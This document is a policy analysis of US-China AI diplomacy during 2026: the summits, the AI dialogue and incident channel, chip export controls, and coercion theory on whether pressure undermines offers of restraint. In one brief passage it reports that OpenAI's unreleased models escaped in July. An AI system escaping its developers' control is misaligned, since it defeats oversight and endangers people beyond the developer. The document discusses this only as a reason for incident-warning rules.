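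Relations were tense in the weeks before the summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a White House memo alleging that Chinese organisations were stealing advanced American AI on an industrial scale. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that had helped Iran attack American forces. The Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply. The summit still went ahead, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI.

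The presidents also agreed to build what both governments call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on May 17, the relationship would rest on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington presented a package of practical deals and Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

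Other commentators mostly judged the summit by what might follow. Fudan University's researchers thought it had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short responses from a Stanford project, American specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels and the chip questions the presidents had left unresolved. Former US officials quoted by Chow said safety talks could serve Washington's own interests by helping it learn about China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn the same things about the United States, so each government has a reason to attend even if it has no intention of slowing down.

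### The September dialogue

Nearly four months later, on September 4, Reuters reported that the governments were preparing to hold the new talks in mid-September. The talks would cover AI safety risks, with Bessent leading the American side, and would be the first formal ones devoted to AI since Trump's return to office. *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), from the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网, relayed that report and the Foreign Ministry's response. Asked to confirm the plan, spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

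Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and discussed trade and AI with him, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also reported that the teams had talked about AI during their economic and trade consultations.

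The AI talks were less separate from the trade talks than Reuters had expected. Security officials and diplomats had led the delegations in Geneva, but in New York the same two men handled both AI and trade on the same day. This gave AI more senior attention but also made it easier for either government to link AI safety to tariffs or chips.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Both announcements refer to the "next exchange", so the governments apparently counted the New York meeting as the first.

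The announcements differ on timing and terminology. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese State Council promised it "in" November. The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". Nothing in the announcement limits the dialogue to machines far more capable than people, though the American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", might suggest that it does.

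Neither government promised to develop AI more slowly. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (November 2026). A few days after the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, as China had also said in Geneva.

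The incident channel could be useful in an emergency, but the governments have published few details. Bessent has said each side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

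OpenAI's unreleased models escaped in July. A similar escape could reach Chinese computers, and the public terms don't settle how soon Washington would have to warn Beijing. A strict rule would require a warning within hours, even if it revealed what an unreleased American model could do. A loose rule would let Washington wait until it had confirmed damage in China, when a warning would be much less useful.

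### From the state visit to Shenzhen

In October, neither government said much about the next exchange. When a reporter asked on October 8 when the dialogue's first session would be and whether senior officials would attend, Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a short item on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Two weeks later, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited sources who said officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the presidents' next meeting. That meeting would be in Shenzhen in November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

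On November 10, two members of Trump's cabinet described the talks differently. In a speech in New York, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less enthusiastic, telling reporters that there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

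The two accounts are compatible because Bessent described plans and Rubio described results. Neither mentioned a slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue Bessent outlined included no commitment to slow AI development, and that he expected competition for technological leadership to continue.

### A new chip rule three days before the summit

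On Monday, November 16, the Commerce Department published a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology", which targets the overseas data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies. The rule requires a US licence for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

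Data centres that already have the chips are affected too. Those that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China have 90 days to obtain an American licence or face further restrictions, according to *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. American officials will consider each application separately.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for some kinds of access at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in American export rules. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model. The rule also takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent chips through a foreign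 subsidiary.

That Monday, China also complained about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had just signed with nine other countries. Asked whether it would affect the summit, Mao said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not divide it along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. But she also said that the two sides were still in contact about the presidents' meeting. Beijing would probably say much the same about the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes as it did about the supply chain agreement.

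Beijing replied to the chip rule on Tuesday. Guo called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings the two sides had reached. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. The ministry asked Washington to return to consultations and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way".

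China's response was milder than its earlier ones. In December 2024, China responded in a day by banning exports of three metals, and in October 2025 it responded in ten days by announcing the rare-earth controls. This time it made a conditional threat, and Xi met Trump two days later as planned.

Beijing may have valued the summit more than a quick reply, or it may have been saving its countermeasures for later bargaining. The 90 days end in mid-February 2027, so Beijing could try to get the rule softened before existing data centres have to comply. It may also have cared less about rented American chips because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic ones. The public statements do not show which of these reasons mattered most.

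### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

His wording was inconsistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. These standards would allow quite different things. If a general ordered an attack by a thousand drones and their software then chose the targets, the attack would meet the last standard, because a human launched it, but would probably fail the first.

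In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian AI. But Xinhua presents it as Xi's recommendation and does not mention a military agreement.

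Yang and Wang (2026) add, in a fuller Xinhua account in Chinese (*习近平会见美国总统特朗普*), that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas where the countries should cooperate more. They list the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and He Lifeng among the Chinese officials present, but nobody from the armed forces. The list is incomplete, so military officers may have been there. Still, the understanding will have no effect unless someone turns it into orders for the armed forces.

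The two governments may have agreed to what Bessent described and chosen to publicise different parts of it. Or Bessent may have treated a general remark by Xi as a firmer commitment than it was. In Lima in 2024, both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons, which left much less room for doubt. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

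Bessent said in the same interview that American AI companies needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also welcomed the new limits on remote access to chips and said competition would not affect the military agreement.

### Did the November session take place?

The governments had promised another exchange on AI by or in November, but there is no clear public evidence that they held a formal session. The exchange was still due on November 17, two days before the presidents met. Neither the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue.

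The presidents' own conversation about AI may have been meant to count as the exchange. Bessent's November speech supports this reading, since he said the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue. Officials could also have met privately, as they seem to have done at the technical level before Rubio spoke. If so, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they compared testing methods, as Bessent had hoped, or traded complaints, as they did in Geneva.

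The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability" relationship, which could give the AI dialogue a timetable. They expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reported that the future of the tariff truce and proposed cuts to import duties would probably be decided there, so the presidents would again have to divide their time between AI and trade.

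### Restraint, or only communication?

The agreements since 2024 ask for very different things:

| Agreement | What the governments agreed to do | Restraint or communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Restraint in using AI, without checks |
| Busan truce, October 2025 | Suspend the American rule on subsidiaries and China's new rare-earth controls | Restraint in trade measures |
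| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Communication |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | Communication |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military operations, by Bessent's account | Restraint in using AI, with the terms unclear |

The Busan truce was the only one of these that worked as conditional restraint. Each government suspended a measure the other wanted gone and could restore it if the other broke the deal. Both could quickly tell whether the deal was holding, because exporters would notice if they needed licences again. AI research is much harder to observe, so the truce is weak evidence that the same method would work for a slowdown. Even on trade, China complained a year later that a new American rule went against what the presidents had agreed.

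The promises about weapons cover only what people let AI do, so both countries could keep them while racing to build more capable AI, including AI that designs its own successors. The promises may still prevent a disaster, particularly if one country would otherwise give software too much authority out of fear that the other already had. But outsiders cannot easily check whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation.

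Neither government has publicly offered to slow AI development if the other does the same. American companies and researchers have proposed such a deal, but Trump and Bessent have argued for staying ahead. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control without saying that anyone should build it more slowly. An official may have raised the idea in private, but that would not be a standing offer.

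Washington has combined competition with talks, but has not yet tried a hedged strategy. China has been willing to discuss AI while the United States tightened chip controls, at least at some times and on some subjects. The US government has never publicly offered restraint, so there is no evidence of how China would respond to such an offer.

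## Do mixed signals weaken both the pressure and the offer?

Critics give two reasons why Washington might fail if it offered restraint while keeping the chip controls in force. Some say Chinese leaders would not believe the offer, because they have watched the controls tighten for four years and would not expect relief whatever China did. Others say the offer would make the controls look negotiable, so allies, companies and Beijing would all wait for them to end.

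Washington could have both problems at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values relief from export controls at 10 and the loss from slowing its AI development at 4, and that nothing else matters. China gains by slowing down only if this raises its chance of relief by more than 40 percentage points. If Chinese leaders expect relief 90% of the time when they comply and 20% of the time when they don't, complying raises their chance by 70 points, so they should accept.

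If years of pressure have cut their trust in the promise from 90% to 50%, complying raises their chance of relief by only 30 points, and they should refuse. They should also refuse if they still trust the promise but think there is a 60% chance that Washington will lift the controls anyway in exchange for something else. Washington would need to reassure them in the first case and stand firm in the second, so a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

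### Why pressure makes relief hard to promise

The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises what the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat credible also make it harder to believe that the punishment will stop if the target complies. A government can show that it is serious by passing laws, recruiting allies and spending money on the threat, but these steps also suggest that it means to punish the target regardless.

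*When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly, 2025), the introduction to Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion*, gives three reasons why states fear they will be punished even if they give in. Their opponent may have attached several demands to the same punishment, so that meeting one brings no relief. Somebody else with the power to punish, such as a legislature or an ally, may want more than the negotiator does. And a concession may reveal something that invites new threats.

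Three things make it harder to trade relief from chip controls for Chinese restraint. American officials have justified the controls largely by China's possible military uses of AI, and a promise to slow research would not remove that concern. Congress can also impose its own controls. And an honest count of China's chips would expose the smuggling routes that supplied some of them.

Pauly's evidence comes from four nuclear programmes, including those of South Africa, Iraq and Iran. South African leaders refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they joined. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he stopped making concessions. Iran accepted limits in 2015 after the Obama administration had separated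 its nuclear demands from its demands about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and after a law had limited Congress's power to block relief.

These states were all much weaker than the United States. The dilemma may be milder with China because it can retaliate. If Washington broke its word on chips, Beijing could restrict rare earths again, so it would not have to rely on American goodwill alone.

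Threats without assurance sometimes work. Pauly found that Iran scaled back its weapons programme in 2003, when it feared an American attack and nobody had tried to reassure it. But it gave up only part of the programme and moved the rest underground or into work it could more easily deny. A similar response from China would be especially dangerous in AI, since it would produce the secret advance an agreement is supposed to prevent.

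*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (Pauly, 2025), the conclusion of Pauly's book, distinguishes military force from sanctions. Force is usually "off" during negotiations, so a government only has to promise not to use it. Sanctions are already "on", so the government has to promise to lift them, which is harder to believe because lifting them requires somebody to act. Chip controls are also already on, so Beijing might find a promise to add no new controls more convincing than a promise to remove old ones, although Beijing would gain less from the first promise.

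Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested part of this reasoning on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had the stronger forces in the region, others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, others that it had later demanded more.

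When China was stronger, participants found its threat more believable but were less confident that it would leave American forces alone if Washington gave in. Their confidence fell about half as much as the threat's credibility rose, so overall they became less willing to resist. A record of keeping agreements made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist.

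So power damaged the assurance but still helped China get its way. That may not be true of chip controls. The typical participant began by thinking that China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left room for more power to make a difference. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already believable, extra power may add little to it while still weakening the assurance. Beijing has no reason to doubt that Washington will restrict chips. (Americans imagining a Chinese threat are, of course, only a rough guide to how Chinese officials react to an American one.)

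A reputation for restraint would help, but the American record is mixed. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 after long efforts to reassure Muammar Qaddafi, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions that it had waived under the nuclear deal with Iran. But as Pauly points out, Iran had signed that deal knowing what had happened to Qaddafi, so a bad reputation does not rule out an agreement.

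### What kind of signal is a standing offer?

Anyone can promise to hold back, so a promise means more if a dishonest government would be reluctant to make it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal credible. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the time, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that would hurt them if they broke it, usually because people at home would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though it raises the risk of war.

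The US government gives up almost nothing by announcing a standing offer of restraint on AI. If the offer is a costly signal at all, it is one that ties hands, meaning that its strength depends on what the government would lose by breaking it. A president who promised to slow American companies and then let them race might lose very little, particularly if he accused China of cheating. Export controls, however, cost American companies sales for as long as they last. Chinese leaders can see that the United States loses something by keeping up the pressure, but they would see no comparable loss from the offer.

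Washington could change this by making an offer that costs it something. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. Installment costs are those a government commits to paying later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are those it pays at once but can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, high costs of all four kinds made a signal more credible, but low costs did so only when they were reducible.

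The government could build an AI data centre designed for foreign inspection, which would be a poor investment unless an agreement went ahead. It could also pay a deposit to a neutral body, which it would get back if it slowed down as promised.

Tying the president's hands can also make the offer less believable. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, Congress passed sanctions that the president could not easily lift, which made punishment more certain but also made relief less certain. A law that kept the chip controls in place whatever China did would have the same effect. Congress could instead commit the president to granting relief, with a law that suspended particular controls once inspectors confirmed Chinese compliance.

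### How distrustful people read a costly signal

Even a costly signal may not persuade the people who most need persuading. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The researchers expected people to accept evidence that fitted their general outlook and dismiss evidence that did not. Consistent with this, those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

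Imagine two Chinese officials, a dove who thinks there is a 60% chance that an American offer is sincere and a hawk who puts it at 20%. Washington then does something that a sincere government would be twice as likely to do as an insincere one. If both officials weighed this evidence correctly, the dove would move to 75% and the hawk to 33%. If the hawk dismisses it and stays at 20%, the gap between them grows from 40 points to 55, and the offer has mostly persuaded the official who already wanted to talk.

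That could still matter if the dove's side has the power to decide. The same habit also affects how Americans judge China's response. A senator who thinks China never keeps its promises may dismiss a real concession as a trick, which gives Beijing less reason to make one.

Kertzer and colleagues studied ordinary Americans, but Chinese reactions to American proposals show similar suspicion. For example, Beijing called Amodei's September plan a Cold War script.

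Chinese scholars had already objected to Anthropic's June 2026 proposal that the leading AI laboratories might slow down or pause together if laboratories in several countries did so and could check on one another. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Fudan University, 2026), researchers at the university's AI governance centre wrote that an initiative based only on agreement among companies could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition". They cited a press report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations, and said that such work made its call for a pause less persuasive. They also noted that Anthropic had filed to go public three days before publishing the proposal.

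Eight days after the proposal, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models. The Fudan writers joked that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the proposal closely and decided to act in time. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that American warnings about dangerous AI lead to new restrictions on foreigners.

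Still, most of the Fudan criticism concerns Anthropic's commercial motives and military work, which relaxing the chip controls would not address. Some of the distrust would remain even if Washington applied no pressure.

Pressure has not stopped China from working on AI safety or discussing it, although it could still stop China from agreeing to slow down. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, blames the controls more directly. It argues that American policy has blocked an international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China. That claim is too strong, since the same essay describes how China presented a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the controls began. The two governments have since agreed to hold regular AI talks.

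One way to reduce suspicion is to apply the same safety rule to everyone. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Chinese authorities had told users to remove Anthropic's models because of an alleged surveillance risk, while American officials were moving towards banning Chinese models from government and company use. MacCarthy proposes that independent auditors test all American and Chinese models for the same dangers before release. Beijing could still object to who wrote the tests, but it would find it harder to call them a measure against China.

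### When the pressure looks negotiable

People who favour strict controls worry more that concessions weaken the pressure. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, argues in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs) that the Busan truce of October 2025 showed the Trump administration was willing to trade its controls away. He thinks this gives allies less reason to cooperate and encourages companies to keep their Chinese business going in case the rules ease.

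American controls leak without allies' help. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and nearly 30% of its sales go to Chinese customers. In *A Strategy of Extraction*, Bauerle Danzman (2026) asks why the Dutch or Japanese governments should keep giving up such sales while Washington grants exemptions in return for a share of the revenue.

A company that hopes for easier export controls has reason to keep its China business ready. Suppose an idle sales operation in China costs a chipmaker $10 million a year and would earn $100 million if the controls eased that year. The operation is worth keeping open if the chance of easing is above 10%. An American offer that raised the chance from 5% to 15% would make it worth keeping, and the company would then have a reason to lobby for the deal. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost sevenfold between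 2024 and 2025. Bauerle Danzman argues that firms spend more on lobbying and less on research when market access depends on the president's discretion.

Beijing can also wait. If its leaders expect to get better chips by threatening to withhold rare earths, or because Nvidia persuades the White House to allow the sales, they have less reason to agree to slow AI development in exchange for them.

This evidence is about controls that Washington relaxed for money or trade concessions, and it may not apply to an offer of relief for verified restraint. Allies gain nothing when the US Treasury takes a quarter of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, but they would gain from a slowdown that made AI less dangerous. They would also know what China had to do before the controls eased. But the Dutch government might still resent learning from a joint statement that ASML's sacrifice had become part of an American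 bargain. Washington would need to agree on the terms with its allies before making China the offer.

What Washington offers to relax also matters. Chung opposes trading the controls away but would let Chinese customers rent American computing power under licence. If Washington offered only that kind of access, ASML and the Dutch government could infer nothing about the controls on chip-making machines, which Washington could keep out of the bargain.

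### Why the two can help each other

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat always needs an assurance. As Cebul and colleagues quote him, "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. On this view, effective pressure includes an offer of relief, because the rival then knows how to make the pressure stop.

Pauly cites a study of the International Criminal Court that found that armed groups linked to people the court had indicted attacked civilians much less at first, but that attacks returned to their old level if the court did not lift the indictments. The groups' leaders seem to have improved their behaviour in the hope of escaping punishment and given up doing so when they saw that it made no difference.

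Strength can also help the offer. A country that could keep racing gives something up when it offers to stop, so its offer is harder to mistake for a plea. A president with a reputation for toughness can make such an offer with less political risk at home, as Richard Nixon showed when he went to China.

According to Yoder, adding assurances to threats is most useful when the other side might otherwise lash out because it expects unacceptable demands later. Bauschard fears a similar reaction to an overwhelming American lead. If Washington seeks a larger lead, it therefore has a greater need to say what it will not do with that lead.

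In Pauly's account, an assurance is most believable when the threat loses its purpose once the other side complies. If American leaders wanted to slow down for their own safety and kept racing only because China did, they would have no reason to race once China had verifiably slowed, so keeping their promise would serve their own interests. Export controls are harder to make conditional, because Washington might want to keep China short of chips even during a slowdown.

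American fears about AI can help diplomacy. If Chinese leaders believe that the US government fears American AI models, they have a reason to trust its offer of mutual restraint. But when Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he gives them a reason to think that America would race anyway.

What a state demands can also affect whether a rival believes its assurances. In a policy brief on Korea for the Toda Peace Institute, Pauly argues that reassurance can accompany deterrence, but that trying to force North Korea to disarm can undermine deterrence. To disarm, a rival must give up something it already has, while deterrence requires it only to refrain from doing something new. A common ceiling on AI capabilities would be closer to deterrence, since China could keep its existing models and develop them up to the limit.

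### Telling a condition from a contradiction

Whether pressure and an offer undermine each other depends on how clearly they are connected. A government that says "We will restrict your chips until you accept inspections, and then we will stop" has told the other side how to end the restrictions. If it says "We want to cooperate, and here is a new restriction," the other side has to guess whether the two are connected. Four tests help distinguish these kinds of message.

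The person who makes the offer has to control the pressure, or at least be able to restrain those who do. In 2017, two secretaries in Trump's cabinet wrote that the United States did not seek to overthrow North Korea's government, while Trump was tweeting that military solutions were "locked and loaded". A North Korean official said he could not understand how the two secretaries could contradict the president so openly.

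**The triggers are public and do not change.** Both sides need to know which action brings which response. Pauly argues that American pressure on Japan failed in 1941 partly because the demands kept changing. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and was cutting it off. When the Japanese ambassador offered concessions in August, President Roosevelt added two more conditions, and in late November his government added ten. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the following month. A clearer message might not have changed Japanese leaders' plans for conquest, but they also concluded that the embargo would never end.

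**The government can lawfully deliver the relief.** A president's promise is weak if Congress can block it. Pauly suggests keeping presidential waivers in sanctions laws, setting up a separate Treasury office for relief, and giving sanctions an expiry date. An automatic expiry date on chip controls would help China trust the offer, but China could then get relief just by waiting.

Relief has to follow compliance quickly enough for the rival to connect the two. New pressure should follow a breach or a refusal that Washington has warned about. If it comes while the rival is still considering the offer, it looks like a decision Washington had already made.

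The American record looks quite different on trade and on AI:

| Test | Busan truce, October 2025 | AI talks and chip controls, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | Mostly: the presidents agreed it, but their governments described the terms differently | Weak: cabinet members described the talks differently, and companies proposed a slowdown that the president opposed |
| Public triggers | Yes: each side suspended named measures for a year | No: Washington has not said what Chinese restraint would loosen the controls |
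| Lawful relief | Yes: each government could suspend its own rules | Partly: the Commerce Department can relax its rules, but a national slowdown would need legislation or the companies' consent |
| Timing | Good: the suspensions covered the same period | Poor: a new chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen summit |

Washington never made an offer of restraint for China to reject, so the record is not enough to conclude that the truce worked because its message was clear, or that Washington got no AI slowdown because its message was confused. The truce was also easier to check than an AI slowdown would be, however clear the message.

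There is also no period without pressure to use as a comparison, since the chip controls have been in force throughout the AI talks. Tariffs, disputes over Taiwan, China's own chip production and the American administration all changed during the same years, and any of them could have affected Beijing's decisions. Outsiders see only what Chinese officials choose to say, and officials who are bargaining have reason to exaggerate how much the controls offend them.

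Washington could learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could publish an offer of mutual restraint and promise to add no new chip controls for six months. If China accepted inspections, that would be good evidence that pressure had not ruined the offer. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Chinese leaders might distrust the promise, expect better terms later, or want to keep building.

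## What does hedging cost?

The United States already bears most of the burden of a hedged strategy, because most of it comes from keeping an AI lead. Adding an offer of restraint would also require money for verification, cause delay if China accepts, and weaken Washington's bargaining power if it makes concessions too early.

### Less time for safety

Developing AI faster to protect the lead leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour in new models. The companies that set the pace bear only a small part of the added risk, and the rest falls on everyone else a dangerous model could harm, including people in countries with no AI industry.

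Competition with China is only one reason American AI companies are in a hurry. They also compete with each other for customers, and would still want to move fast if China had no AI industry. A deal with China would therefore give American companies more time for safety only if it limited them too.

Until China accepts, a hedge that keeps those companies at full speed is as dangerous as competing without offering restraint. By Gan's rough figures, a one-year mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. Offering the pause would lower the overall risk to about 67% if China had a one-in-four chance of accepting, and would not lower it at all if China were certain to refuse.

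### Lost chip sales

Export controls hedge by slowing the rival, and most of their cost is lost sales. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). The research firm IDC put its share at 55% in 2025 (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). By the first half of 2026 it was 34% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Huang has complained that the controls force Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion.

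That figure overstates what the controls cost, because China also blocks sales. In early November, about 600,000 H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. It then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bessent mentioned a lack of orders, but prices suggest that Chinese companies still want the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times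 the price a year earlier.

Nvidia can also sell China weaker chips that the controls allow. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Nvidia may not deliver them all, but even a third of those orders would be worth far more than the quarter's licensed sales.

Nvidia can also make up some of the loss elsewhere. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) pointed out that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips need much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity. When these are scarce, Nvidia can use the memory and capacity that Chinese orders would have taken to make chips for other customers. Nvidia's shareholders bear the rest of the loss, the US government collects less from its 25% charge on H200s bound for China, and Chinese buyers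 pay higher prices.

### A push for Chinese chipmakers

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the IDC figures. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. Huawei and the next four Chinese chipmakers together had 47% of the market. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in all of 2026, 136% more than in 2025.

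The controls caused part of this growth, and lifting them would not undo it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in July 2025 when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the weaker H20, argued that Chinese companies would keep supporting domestic chips in case the United States cut them off again. The Trump administration also seemed willing to allow better American chips into China as Chinese ones improved, which gave China another reason to improve its own. IFP warned against large H200 sales but agreed that they would do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

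Nvidia bears this cost through lost customers. Future American governments will bear it too, because a threat to withhold chips will worry Beijing less.

Controls on chips have brought Chinese chipmakers more customers, but controls on equipment still limit the quality and number of chips they can make. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about six million. Huawei's best 2026 chip has about one-seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, partly because its manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

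### How large is the advantage in computing power?

The export controls are supposed to give the United States far more computing power than China. In December 2025, IFP forecast that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China bought and whether American developers could use a faster, less precise form of arithmetic that Blackwell chips support.

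Neither scenario came true. Washington allowed sales with conditions, and IFP (2026) estimated in March that the new rules could permit exports of up to a million chips. Beijing then let in only some of the chips.

The effect of this can be roughly estimated in H100s, since an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. By Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, and Nvidia's is about 25 times that. If an H200 costs $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 of them, which would lower the ratio only to about 22. If Beijing also let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the ratio would fall to about 13. With a million H200s in China, it would be about 10.

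The collapse that IFP forecast did not happen, largely because Beijing kept the chips out, so IFP may still be right about what unlimited sales would do. But it seems to have underestimated Chinese production. In March it estimated that a million chips would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in 2026. By Somala and Bye's later estimate, they would have only about a third more than Huawei's output alone.

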